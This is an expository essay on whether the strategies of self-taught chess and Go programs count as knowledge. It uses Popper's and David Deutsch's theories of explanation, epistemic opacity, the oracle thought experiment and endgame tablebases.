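# Knowledge as explanation: David Deutsch's view and the strategies of self-taught game programs

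## Background: Popper's theory of knowledge and self-taught game programs

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any person. Much of their strength comes from neural networks, which are very large collections of numbers set through millions of practice games rather than written by programmers. Such a program can output a score for a move and a list of likely continuations, but it cannot explain why the move is good. The people who built it usually cannot explain much more. The program plays as though it knew a great deal about the game, which raises the question of whether it knows anything at all.

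The British physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, argues in two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that progress of every kind comes from the search for good explanations of what is there, how it works and why. A program that wins without explaining anything fits this account badly, but Deutsch need not deny that it contains knowledge, because he also thinks that genes contain knowledge, and genes explain nothing. The slogan "knowledge requires explanation" therefore overstates his view.

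Much of Deutsch's thinking about knowledge comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994). Popper's theory is easiest to understand in contrast to the account it opposes.

### Justified true belief

Most textbooks start from the idea that knowledge is justified true belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets it out, a person knows a proposition P exactly when three things hold:

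1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. The person has justification for that belief.

The last condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who calls tails for no reason and turns out to be right did not know how the coin would land.

Philosophers often call this the traditional analysis. The name is somewhat misleading, because critics of the analysis gave it its standard form in the twentieth century. Nearly all philosophers now accept that the three conditions are not enough for knowledge. In a counterexample from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, thirsty people see a mirage, walk towards it, and happen to find real water under a rock at that spot. Their belief that there was water there was true and based on what they saw, but it was true only by luck.

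The justified-true-belief account is hard to apply to a chess program that plays a winning knight sacrifice. The sacrifice does win, so the truth condition is met, but it is far from obvious that anything in the machine believes anything. Whether the justification condition is met depends on the theory of justification. Internalists look for support within the subject's own mind. Process reliabilists count a belief as justified when it comes from a process that mostly yields true beliefs, and a strong chess program is a very reliable process. Oddly, on the reliabilist view, a human player who believes that a move is best because the program recommends it may well have a justified true belief, and so perhaps knowledge, without being able to say anything about why the move works.

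Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* recounts that in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates distinguishes knowledge from correct opinion by "an account of the reason why". By that standard, the player who copies the machine has only a correct opinion. Deutsch's emphasis on explanation is closer to the *Meno* than to the modern notion of justification, which requires good support but does not require that support to explain anything.

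Another difficulty is that the textbook account deals with knowing *that* something is so, and leaves knowing *how* to do something, such as ride a bicycle, to a separate dispute. A chess strategy looks more like know-how than like a list of propositions, so the account doesn't apply well to the strategies that make these programs interesting.

### Popper: guesses, criticism and knowledge without a knower

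Popper thought that the whole approach began in the wrong place. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, complains that "belief philosophers" such as Descartes, Locke, Hume and Russell set out to study scientific knowledge and ended up studying states of mind. Scientists often do not claim to know that their theories are true, or even to believe them. They guess, and then they look for what is wrong with the guess. Popper wrote the process as a schema:

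P₁ → TT → EE → P₂

Popper's schema starts with a problem, P₁. Someone proposes a tentative theory, TT. The next step is error elimination, EE, through argument or experiment. This leaves a new problem, P₂, which usually nobody intended to raise. No step proves the theory true or requires anyone to believe it.

Popper applied the same schema to animals and to evolution, but scientists eliminate errors deliberately, and they look for them in statements. An animal may die because of a false expectation, while a scientist can reject a false theory and survive. This is possible only if the theory exists outside the scientist's head, in language, where other people can examine it.

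Popper distinguished three "worlds". The first contains physical objects, the second mental states, and the "third world" the contents of thought: theories, problems and arguments, including false theories and problems that nobody has noticed. Two thought experiments are meant to show that this third world is real. In the first, a disaster destroys all machines and tools, along with everyone's memory of how to make and use them, but libraries and the ability to learn from them survive. Civilisation would recover, after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery would take many millennia. People's minds just after the disaster are in nearly the same state in both cases, so the difference in recovery must come from what the books contain.

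Popper's most useful example here is a set of logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. The tables go to libraries, where they may sit for years, and nobody may ever look at many of the figures. Popper holds that each figure is a piece of objective knowledge even though nobody discovered it or believes it, and he calls this "knowledge without a knower".

*The Devaluation of the Subject in Popper's Theory of World 3* (2016) disputes this separation. It argues that Popper wanted knowledge to be independent of subjects but also gave the critical subject a creative part in it, and never united the two ideas. The objection seems fair when applied to the growth of knowledge, because someone has to criticise a table. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that a table on a shelf already holds knowledge.

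For Popper, a book belongs to the third world only if somebody could in principle decipher or understand it, even if nobody ever does. Logarithm tables meet this condition easily, because each figure amounts to a small theorem that anyone with enough patience can check. The condition must have seemed unproblematic in 1968, but it is less clear that a trained neural network meets it.

### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

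No computer can play out every possible game of chess, because there are far too many. A program therefore uses *search*, examining some of the possible continuations before it plays a move. At some depth it has to stop and give the position it has reached a numerical score. Much of the history of game programs is about how they get that score.

The chess knowledge in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, came from people. Engineers, with help from grandmasters, wrote rules that assigned points for features such as a safe king or a well-placed rook. The machine applied those rules to about 200 million positions a second. No person could follow the whole calculation, but the engineers could explain what a particular rule was for.

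This approach worked poorly for Go, which has many more legal moves than chess and for which nobody managed to write good rules for scoring a position. The company DeepMind turned to neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, here a board position, into an output. The computation depends on the network's *weights*, adjustable numbers of which there are often tens of millions. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to a target.

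Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains the two main outputs of a game program's network. The *policy* gives a probability to each legal move in a position, and the *value* is a single number for how promising the position is. The policy directs the search towards moves worth examining, and the value replaces hand-written rules like Deep Blue's. The network can also play well without search. Using its network's policy alone, Leela, the open-source chess program whose engine is Lc0, reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

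DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved through *self-play*, training in which a program learns from games against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, used no human games. It started from the rules and used a single algorithm to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. Chess players argued at length about whether its match against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, had been fair. *Leela Chess Zero*, an article from the chess site ChessBase, calls this dispute a distraction, because an entirely new method had produced a world-class chess program in 24 hours.

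In 2026 the strongest chess and Go programs combine search with a neural network that owes its skill, directly or indirectly, to self-play. The chess program Stockfish used hand-written rules, as Deep Blue had, until its developers removed the last of them with version 16.1 in 2024. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network, itself trained on self-play, had scored. Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship in April 2026 by 59 points to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, although Leela has beaten it in some other recent events. In Go, volunteers training the open-source program KataGo have contributed more than 106 million games of self-play since November 2020.

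The best programs now play chess and Go far better than people do. Stockfish's developers describe their chess program as stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware. In Go, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, but he had a handicap of two stones. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this put him about eighteen and a half points ahead at the start of the deciding game, in which he had five hours to think while KataGo had to make each move within twenty seconds. Korean commentators still thought the result remarkable, since KataGo had easily beaten other professionals at the same handicap.

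### What it means to call a program opaque

Anyone can download KataGo's weights and, in principle, work through by hand the arithmetic that leads from a position to a move, though this would take longer than a human lifetime. Someone who did so would know every step of the calculation but would still have no answer to a question like "why does the stone belong there?"

The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual term for this in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of it that matter for knowledge. It is *essentially* opaque if a being of that kind could never know them all. Opacity in this sense depends on the knower, so the same program can be opaque to one person and less so to another, or opaque this year and clearer the next.

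Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, and he borrowed an example from the physicist Steven Weinberg in which a computer tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be "a mountain of computer tape". It would contain all the facts, but nobody could find what a physicist wants to know, such as the turbulence or the temperature, just by reading it.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) applies the idea to machine learning and specifies that the "elements that matter" are those a person can cite to explain the output. Weights often can't be used this way. Zednik observes that developers can normally see every weight, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. What counts as an explanation also depends on who is asking. A programmer looking for a fault may want to know about an internal variable, while a chess player wants to know about the king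 and the pawns.

Taken strictly, the word "all" in Humphreys's definition makes Deep Blue opaque too, and makes a pocket calculator opaque to most people who own one. *Opacity thought through* instead treats opacity as a matter of degree: a method is opaque to the extent that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. That suits game programs better because it shows what changed between 1997 and 2017. Deep Blue and AlphaZero both calculated far more than anybody could follow, but only Deep Blue's makers could give reasons for the way it scored a position. In what follows, a system is *opaque* to a person who cannot follow its workings well enough to see why it produced an output.

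There is some dispute about whether epistemic opacity always results from people's limitations. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some cases, including some in machine learning, do not. If that is right, a cleverer reader of the printout might understand it no better.

A file of network weights meets, in a thin sense, Popper's condition that somebody could in principle decipher it. Running the network on any position produces a list of moves with probabilities, so the file works like an enormous table of recommendations, most of which nobody will ever look up. It is harder to say whether anybody could understand what makes the recommended moves good. But Popper asked only for possibility in principle, and a network's opacity to everyone today does not show that it must remain opaque. Opacity alone is therefore a poor reason for denying that the file contains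 knowledge in Popper's sense.

A better reason to doubt that a trained network contains objective knowledge is that a single weight, unlike an entry in a logarithm table, is not a statement that can be true or false. A policy looks more like what Popper called *subjective* knowledge, which he defined as inborn dispositions to act together with their acquired modifications. But there may be no subject to have these dispositions, so a trained network does not fit easily into either of Popper's categories.

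### Three questions

Arguments about self-taught programs often run together three questions that can have different answers.

- **Is the strategy knowledge?** This concerns the information in the network. Popper's logarithm tables show how someone could say yes without supposing that there is a mind anywhere in the machine.
- **Is the program a knower?** This asks whether the program believes or understands anything. The justified-true-belief account cannot credit the program with knowledge until someone has settled at least the part about belief. Popper's account can leave it open.
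- **Do people gain knowledge from the program?** This concerns players and researchers, and what they can state or do after studying the program that they could not before.

The unread logarithm tables contain knowledge, but they don't understand anything and have not yet improved anyone's understanding. These are separate matters, and confusing them leads to mistakes about AlphaZero. Its lack of understanding does not show that its network contains no knowledge, since books don't understand anything either. Humanity might now understand chess better than it did, but the program's wins do not establish this.

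Shin's match shows how hard it can be to settle the question about people. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes the match as an attempt to show that humans can learn to play better with the help of AI, and says that AI has strongly influenced Shin's approach to the game. Shin evidently learned something, but a player can improve by memorising a machine's moves or by working out the reasons behind them, and a score of two games to one does not show which he did.

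## What Deutsch means by knowledge, explanation and reach

A trained network is hard to classify under Popper's theory, because it contains no statements and may not belong to any knowing subject. Deutsch keeps the idea of knowledge without a knower, but he defines knowledge by what the information does, whether or not it takes the form of statements.

### Information that keeps itself in being

In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defines knowledge as information that, once physically embodied in a suitable environment, tends to cause itself to remain embodied. Constructor theory is his proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible and which are not. A *constructor* is anything that causes a transformation and keeps the ability to cause it again, roughly like a catalyst in chemistry.

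Deutsch's example is the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians kept as a monument by replacing each plank as it decayed. Eventually none of the original planks remained. The people who repaired it died too, and any scroll that showed the ship's shape would have needed recopying. Only information lasted throughout: the shape of the ship, and the ideas that led each generation of Athenians to keep repairing it. Deutsch concludes that this information was the constructor that kept turning a decaying ship into a sound one. He regards knowledge as the most important constructor of this abstract kind.

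The words "cause itself" exclude information that merely lasts. A dinosaur's footprint may survive in rock for a hundred million years, but its shape does nothing to preserve it, and a different footprint would have lasted just as long. The definition specifies a "suitable environment" because no information has effects on its own, just as DNA in a jar of alcohol doesn't build an animal.

The definition does not mention truth, belief or justification. In *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, a master's thesis that restates and extends Deutsch's view, Molnar (2021) says that knowledge in this sense is neither justified nor true. Molnar also states that the information causes itself to persist while most variants of it do not, a comparison that Deutsch's wording leaves implicit.

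Oddly, by this definition a chain letter that frightens people into copying it seems to contain knowledge of how to get people to copy it, since its wording causes its survival and a duller letter would die out. This holds even though everything the letter says about bad luck is false. Deutsch does mention surviving criticism and testing as ways in which knowledge persists, but he lists them beside surviving random noise. Surviving criticism can't be a condition for all knowledge, because genes contain knowledge and nobody criticises them.

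Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026), in *Tests of constructor theory*, describe the physical theory of knowledge as "currently under development". They conjecture that systems which deteriorate less in a noisy environment must contain more knowledge, and they suggest testing this by exposing organisms or artificial self-maintaining systems to heat, radiation or chemical disturbance. The experimenters would need to know how much knowledge each system contained, but for now the definition is more useful for identifying knowledge than for quantifying it. There is no direct measure, so the paper offers stand-ins, such as algorithmic complexity or the capacity to correct errors.

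### Why genes have little reach

Genes are the clearest case of knowledge that exists without anyone knowing it. A wolf's genes cause raw materials to become a wolf, and if the wolf breeds, it passes on copies of them. Mutation keeps producing variants, but most of those that have any effect make a worse wolf and tend to disappear. The genes therefore help to cause their own survival, as the definition requires. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, argues more generally that under laws of physics that contain no ready-made designs for organisms, every accurate constructor must contain knowledge, in the form of a recipe that can be copied.

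In *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch says that biological knowledge has limited *reach* because it is non-explanatory. Reach is the ability of an idea to solve problems beyond those it was created to solve. The genes for a wolf's winter coat are a recipe for growing it, but they don't include the fact that air trapped between hairs slows the loss of heat. The coat solves a problem that the wolf's ancestors had. A person who understands why it works can use trapped air in a sleeping bag or a double-glazed window, without waiting for thousands of generations of selection.

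Knowledge that contains no explanation can still be useful beyond its original purpose, though usually not far beyond it. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly, although mutation and selection had to reshape them for flight. Deutsch discusses a much bigger exception, the genetic code, the system by which DNA specifies proteins. It reached its present form when all life was microscopic, and it still works almost unchanged in oak trees and whales. A lack of explanation makes wide reach unlikely but not impossible, so a game program's reach has to be tested rather than deduced from that lack.

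### What an explanation adds

In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) describes a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for the *explicanda*, the things that need explaining. For example, if the explicandum is the blueness of the sky, the explanation is that air scatters light of different energies by different amounts, which nobody perceives directly.

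Deutsch argues that a theory can predict accurately without giving any understanding. In *The Theory of Everything*, the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, he imagines memorising a formula that gives the position of any planet at any time. The formula is much better than an archive of observations, because it covers infinitely many dates that the archive doesn't. It may also be more accurate about the past, since observations contain errors. But memorising the formula gives no more understanding of the planets than memorising the archive. General relativity both predicts where the planets will be and explains why, by describing gravity in terms of the curvature of space and time.

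A testable theory can still be a bad explanation. Deutsch's example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but probably nobody ever will, because it doesn't explain how grass would act on a cold. He thinks scientists reject the overwhelming majority of theories as bad explanations, without testing them.

### The seasons

Deutsch's best-known example of a bad explanation is a Greek myth. Hades, god of the underworld, abducts Persephone. Her mother Demeter, goddess of the harvest, secures her release on the condition that Persephone return to Hades for part of every year. While Persephone is away, Demeter grieves and the world turns cold.

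The myth accounts for winter, but so would countless others. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) notes that another deity or another agreement would do equally well. In *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, Elton (2020) separates two ways of altering the story: exchanging the gods while keeping the predictions, and changing the predictions to suit whatever happens. Suppose the Greeks had discovered that Australia is warm during the Greek winter. That would contradict the myth as told, but Deutsch shows how easily a believer could repair it by saying that Demeter, in her grief, drives the warmth away from where she is, and it goes south.

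The modern explanation begins with the Earth's axis, which leans about 23.4° from the perpendicular to the Earth's orbit and points in nearly the same direction all year. Each hemisphere therefore leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. Outside the tropics, the height of the noon Sun above the horizon follows directly:

midsummer: 90° − latitude + 23.4°

midwinter: 90° − latitude − 23.4°

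At 50° north, the latitude of Prague, the noon Sun is about 63° above the horizon in midsummer and 17° in midwinter. A higher Sun concentrates its light on a smaller area, so each square metre of level ground gets roughly three times as much sunlight at noon in midsummer as in midwinter, ignoring the effect of the atmosphere. The same geometry gives about sixteen hours of daylight in June and eight in December.

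The axial-tilt explanation of the seasons is *hard to vary* in Deutsch's sense, meaning that changing its details spoils the account. Suppose someone changed the tilt in the explanation to 10° so that it predicted milder winters. It would then also predict that the noon Sun climbs only 20° between midwinter and midsummer. The Sun actually climbs 47°, which anyone can check by measuring the shadow of a stick. Nor could the tilt explain winter across the whole Earth at once, since one hemisphere leans towards the Sun when the other leans away. Elton notes that the explanation has a few adjustable numbers, such as the angle, but consists mostly of geometrical deductions that nobody can adjust.

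The explanation also has reach. Mars's axis is tilted by about 25° and the planet has seasons, while Jupiter's is tilted by only about 3° and the planet hardly has any. The same argument that people developed to explain Earth's seasons accounts for this difference.

### Stating the criterion exactly

Deutsch's paper on experimental tests is about as exact as he gets, and even there he says that he does not need precise criteria for a good explanation. He uses three marks of a bad one. An explanation is bad to the extent that

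1. it seems not to account for its explicanda,
2. it seems to conflict with other explanations that are good, or
3. someone could easily adapt it to account for anything.

The third mark of a bad explanation is that it is easy to vary. Conversely, Deutsch says an explanation is better the more tightly it is constrained by what it explains and by other good explanations.

In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch requires any change to a background assumption to be a good explanation itself. An example from nuclear physics shows how this rule applies. Experiments in the 1920s suggested that energy disappeared during beta decay, a form of radioactivity, and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli guessed that an unknown particle was carrying it away. Taken alone, this guess looks no better than changing the Demeter myth so that her warmth goes south. Deutsch thinks that if the particle had done nothing except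 save the conservation of energy, physicists would have dropped both the particle and the principle. But it soon accounted for other observations, and nuclear physics could not do without it.

Others have tried to turn the criterion into mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give each explanation E a score:

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E)

Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data if the explanation is true, and k(E) is a measure of the explanation's complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that generates it. E counts as hard to vary when its score is a local maximum, meaning that changing a few of its symbols never gives a higher-scoring explanation. Adding an excuse to a theory makes it more complex, so the excuse raises the score only if the better fit outweighs the added complexity.

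The formula captures what is wrong with excuses, but it could count the Demeter myth as hard to vary. Replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long changes neither term, so there may be no small edit that improves the myth's score. Requiring every edit to lower the score would exclude the myth, but it would also exclude the tilt theory, since renaming the angle doesn't make that theory worse. A workable definition has to distinguish a change of content from a change of label, which counting symbols can't do. The formula also relies on probabilities, which Deutsch wants to remove from scientific method altogether.

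### Is the criterion too vague?

Some critics think Deutsch's "hard to vary" criterion is simplicity under another name. *Deutsch and Yudkowsky on scientific explanation*, a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, finds it very similar to the usual preference for simple theories. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the worldview of david deutsch* goes further and calls it a form of Occam's razor that is "rather subjective" compared with measuring the length of a program. According to Elton, Deutsch replies that many simple explanations are easy to vary. "Demeter did it" is an example of a very short explanation that is easy to vary.

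That answer isn't decisive. "Demeter did it" is short because it leaves nearly everything out. A believer would have to add the length of the day at every latitude one figure at a time, and the result would be enormous. If simplicity means the length of a theory that yields the facts, the tilt theory wins on simplicity too. Still, the two standards seem to measure different things, one a theory's size and the other the number of its rivals that would have done equally well.

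Another complaint is that the criterion is circular. Bradley (2017), in *Deutsch on the Epistemic Problem in Everettian Quantum Theory*, discusses a case from Deutsch's paper in which one theory predicts a particular result for an experiment. Its rival implies only that every possible result will happen, each observed by a different version of the experimenter. The experimenters repeat the experiment and get the same result each time. Deutsch counts the rival as refuted, even though none of its predictions failed, because it doesn't explain why this result appeared and not the others. Bradley replies that the rival does imply that the result will happen, and asks why that isn't an explanation. The only answer Bradley can find in Deutsch is that the rival seems not to "account for" the result, which just restates the claim that it doesn't explain it.

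Deutsch could appeal to the third mark here, since the rival would have fitted any run of results equally well. But the third mark also contains the words "account for", so Bradley is right that nothing in the list defines explanation without presupposing it. Deutsch more or less admits this when he writes that explanation "cannot be defined unambiguously", because people can always invent new kinds. Darwin's explanation was of a new kind because it did not involve predicting future species from past ones.

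He also accepts that how good an explanation a theory is depends on what else people know at the time, even though its truth never changes, and that a good explanation may even be less true than a bad one. For example, when Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912, it clashed with what geophysicists thought they knew about the strength of the Earth's crust, and he had no workable account of what moved the continents. It was a poor explanation by Deutsch's second mark, even though it was closer to the truth than the theories that beat it.

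How much this matters depends on what the criterion is used for. Deutsch wants it to help people find faults in their theories. If two scientists disagree about what counts as an explanation, they will pursue different research, and one of them may find something that both regard as a problem. That seems good enough for science. The criterion is less useful for deciding whether a particular neural network contains an explanation, because two people could apply it in good faith and disagree.

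### What Deutsch calls knowledge

Deutsch does not limit knowledge to explanations, though some of his remarks can sound as though he does. *The Theory of Everything* opens with a childhood memory of hearing that, in ancient times, a very learned person could know everything that was known. He hoped this might still be possible, adding, "By 'known' I meant understood." In context he is choosing one sense of an ordinary word, and he says his hope had nothing to do with knowing facts like those in a telephone directory. Later in the chapter he grants that a machine able to predict the result of any experiment, with no explanations, would "in some sense" contain the knowledge needed to build a starship. The same book describes genes as embodying knowledge about their surroundings, so the treatment of genes in *Constructor Theory* fifteen years later was not a change of mind.

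His remarks about AI follow the same pattern. In *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, Peter Werkhoven brought up new antibiotics that AI had discovered. Deutsch thought the programs had matched chemical properties with properties of cells or bacteria, and added, "That's not really explanatory knowledge." He was objecting only to the word "explanatory". When Werkhoven asked about programs that find regularities in complex patterns, Deutsch again refused to call the result explanatory, because "the knowledge has been programmed beforehand". Whether that describes self-taught programs fairly depends on who created the knowledge in them, a question which assumes that they contain some.

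In the same interview, Deutsch says that a chess program that beats the world champion can't write a book about how it won, because "it doesn't know what it's done". Here "know" plainly means "understand". We can consistently say that the knowledge is in the program and that the program doesn't know what it did, just as we can say both things about a wolf.

Deutsch therefore recognizes more than one kind of knowledge, and he ranks them. He puts explanatory knowledge first because it has reach and because people can find and replace a faulty part of an explanation. His view doesn't rule out AlphaZero's strategy as knowledge merely because nobody can explain it, since that test would also rule out the knowledge in genes, which he accepts.

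### Applying the definitions to a trained policy

A policy, which gives a probability to each legal move, consists of millions of weights. Most large random changes to those weights ruin the play, but small changes often make no difference, and engineers routinely round the weights to save computing time. Similarly, many genetic mutations have no effect, but scrambling a gene almost always destroys its function. Both the weights and the gene are arranged in one of the rare ways that suit a purpose.

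Deutsch's definition also requires the information to help keep itself in existence. Wheat is a reasonable comparison, since its genes persist largely because farmers find the plant useful and keep sowing it. A chess policy persists in an environment of computers and people who care about chess. They copy a strong network onto thousands of computers because it plays well, and they delete weak ones. By this standard the policy qualifies as knowledge, though people play such a large role in its survival that a strict reader might give them more of the credit.

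The policy recommends moves but doesn't explain them. It may put a probability of 0.6 on a knight sacrifice, but that output contains no statement about the opponent's king, the open file or anything else on the board. The network's value output is closer to a claim, because a score for the position can turn out to be wrong. But the score is still a prediction without a reason, like a planet's position calculated from a memorised formula.

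For this reason the policy is not even a bad explanation. The Demeter myth is a bad explanation, but it gives an account of what exists and how that causes winter, so a critic can ask why the goddess should be Demeter and not another. A critic of the policy can usefully show that a recommended move loses, but the network contains no stated claim to reject. Further training may correct the mistake by slightly changing millions of numbers, without anyone learning what was wrong.

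Ayonrinde and Jaburi favour a more generous view, on which networks contain internal structures that "can be understood as providing implicit explanations". They connect explanation closely with compression, and a network that generalises well has compressed something. Deutsch's planetary formula is a counterexample, since it compresses the archive enormously but explains nothing. The comparison with genes suggests a distinction between a structure and an explanation of it. A biologist's account of how the wolf's eye works explains something really present in the wolf, but the genes did not contain that account. Likewise, if researchers find a structure in a chess network that tracks the safety of the king, the explanation is the account they then write.

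### Elton's paper and what followed

Daniel Elton's 2020 paper was, as far as he knew, the first published attempt to apply the hard-to-vary criterion to deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Elton treats theories and networks alike as functions that turn observations into predictions, which lets him compare them but sets aside the difference between an explanation and a pure prediction. Deutsch's argument depends on that difference, so the paper is about whether networks share one property of explanations, that of being hard to vary.

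Elton divides the property in two. *Internal variability* is how much a model can change inside while still making the same predictions. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Elton proposes measuring internal variability by the size of the set of equally good models. Neural networks seem to do badly on this measure, because networks trained from different random starting weights can reach the same accuracy while relying on different features.

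*External variability* is how much a model has to change to fit new data. Elton proposes measuring it with a concept from algorithmic information theory, the length of the shortest program that produces what the new data require, given the existing model. A theory with great reach would need hardly any change, while a network that has to be retrained for each new situation would need a lot.

Elton measured neither quantity. He knew of no easy way to find the size of the Rashomon set, and no general procedure can calculate the shortest program, though it can be approximated. Elton argues that deep learning adjusts highly variable models until they fit, while science proposes theories that people must throw out whole if they fail. He suspects that the human brain does both. To illustrate the difference, he mentions a system from his earlier work, trained on explosives and propellants, which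 predicted that a sugar molecule would have high explosive energy.

The comparison with genes becomes more precise if we distinguish being adapted to a purpose, which means that most alternatives fail, from being hard to vary in Deutsch's sense, which means that good alternatives are scarce. A policy can be adapted without being hard to vary. Most large changes to its weights ruin the play, yet very many other settings, far from the original, would play equally well. Some of these differ only in labelling. The 256 units in a layer of a simple network can change places, along with their connections, in 256 × 255 × 254 × … × 1 ways without affecting the output, which is no more significant than renaming the angle of tilt. Differences between networks that rely on different features matter more, because they are differences in content.

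Elton's broader claim, that certain kinds of extrapolation will always be beyond deep learning, has held up less well than the definitions. It rests on failures by systems built before 2021, including the language model GPT-3, which failed on everyday questions that its successors handle easily. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* nevertheless repeated the claim in 2024, arguing that explanations can extrapolate in a way that methods such as deep learning "cannot manage".

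*Problems in AI, their roots in philosophy, and implications for science* (2024) draws on Popper and Deutsch to argue that AI is a tool for creating explanatory knowledge but never creates it itself. One of its reasons is that generative models learn to produce samples close to their training data. This reason does not fit AlphaZero well, because AlphaZero started with no games to imitate and generated its own. The conclusion might still hold for AlphaZero for the simpler reason that its network outputs moves and scores, which are not explanations.

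Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the criterion for a different purpose, to judge researchers' explanations of networks. They rank it among the most important virtues for choosing between such explanations. They cite two research teams that studied the same model on the same task and published accounts of its mechanism that can't both be right. Each account looked valid on its own, and the field had no agreed way to say which was better.

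## The oracle argument, and chess endgames where an oracle exists

If a neural network recommended good enough moves without giving reasons, what would anyone still need an explanation for? Deutsch answered a version of this question twenty years before AlphaZero. In *The Theory of Everything*, he imagines a machine whose predictions never fail and works out what people could and could not do with it.

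### The oracle and the spaceship

Deutsch uses the thought experiment to attack *instrumentalism*, the view that a scientific theory is only a tool for predicting the results of experiments. To an instrumentalist, anything a theory adds about unseen things, such as curved space, is at best an aid to memory. Deutsch quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who wrote that "it simply doesn't matter" whether we attribute what appears on astronomers' photographs to gravitational fields or to the curvature of space and time. If Weinberg was right, people with a perfect source of predictions would have no use for theories, except perhaps as entertainment.

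Deutsch supposes that an extraterrestrial scientist gives us an "oracle" that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. In his example, we want to use it to build an interstellar spaceship.

1. The oracle only answers questions about experiments, so we have to give it a design for the ship and the details of a test flight. It can't produce the design.
2. Suppose it predicts that the ship will explode on take-off. It can't tell us how to prevent the explosion.
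3. To improve the design we need some idea of what might cause an explosion, and for that we have to understand how the ship is supposed to work.
4. Research in physics runs into the same difficulty. Someone has to think of a theory, and of an experiment that would test it, before there is anything to ask.

Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments but not theories. It would still be very useful, since engineers could do without prototypes and test pilots could work safely in simulators. Some experiments, though, would be harder to describe to the oracle than to perform. He points out that we already have one such oracle, the physical world, which gives us the result of any experiment we carry out but no explanation.

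The phrase "any possible experiment" leaves a loophole. One possible experiment is to put a thousand good engineers in a building for ten years and see what they design. An oracle that predicted every experiment would predict their spaceship, along with their reasons for the design. Deutsch could answer that nobody could describe a thousand engineers accurately enough to ask the question, or that the explanations would still come from people, since the oracle would be predicting what people think of. Both answers seem reasonable, but they narrow the conclusion to the claim that prediction can't replace explanation unless the predictions include someone's explanations.

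It is also doubtful that the argument refutes instrumentalism. An instrumentalist could agree that engineers need explanations to think of designs, but still deny that the explanations describe anything real, because a useful fiction might serve the same purpose. This matters less for game programs, where the dispute is about what explanations are good for, and the argument is much stronger on that point.

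Deutsch allows one partial exception for weather forecasting, where we might be almost as satisfied with an oracle as with a theory, but only if the oracle's forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts are neither, so forecasters explain them, which helps people judge how far to trust a forecast and what it means for where they live. For example, Deutsch would take more precautions against tomorrow's wind if forecasters expected it to come from a distant hurricane rather than a nearby area of high pressure.

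### How to build a tablebase

People have built a perfect oracle for chess positions with few pieces. The oracle is an *endgame tablebase*, a computed table that gives the result under perfect play, and the moves that achieve it, for every position with up to a certain number of pieces, counting the kings.

An ordinary chess program looks forward from the position on the board, and at some depth it has to stop and estimate. The computer that builds a tablebase starts from the end of the game and works backwards, so it never has to estimate anything. Let *d* be the number of turns left until checkmate, counting the turns of both players. The computer assigns it by three rules:

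- If the player to move is already checkmated, *d* = 0.
- If the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the position is won, and *d* is 1 plus the smallest *d* among those lost positions.
- If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, the position is lost, and *d* is 1 plus the largest *d* among them.

The winner takes the quickest route and the loser the slowest. The computer applies the rules repeatedly until no new position gets a number, and any position still without a number is a draw.

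Here is a small part of the table for king and queen against king, built from two checkmates in which the white king protects the queen.

| *d* | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | b7 | b8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | g7 | b8 | White | The queen goes to b7 |
| 1 | c6 | g7 | d8 | White | The queen goes to d7 |
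| 2 | c6 | g7 | c8 | Black | The king can go only to b8 or d8, and both lose |
| 3 | c5 | g7 | c8 | White | The king goes to c6 |

White therefore wins from the position in the last row by moving the king. The move gives no check and makes no obvious threat, so it might surprise a beginner. The computer needs no concept of a threat or a plan to find it, because it has already labelled the resulting position.

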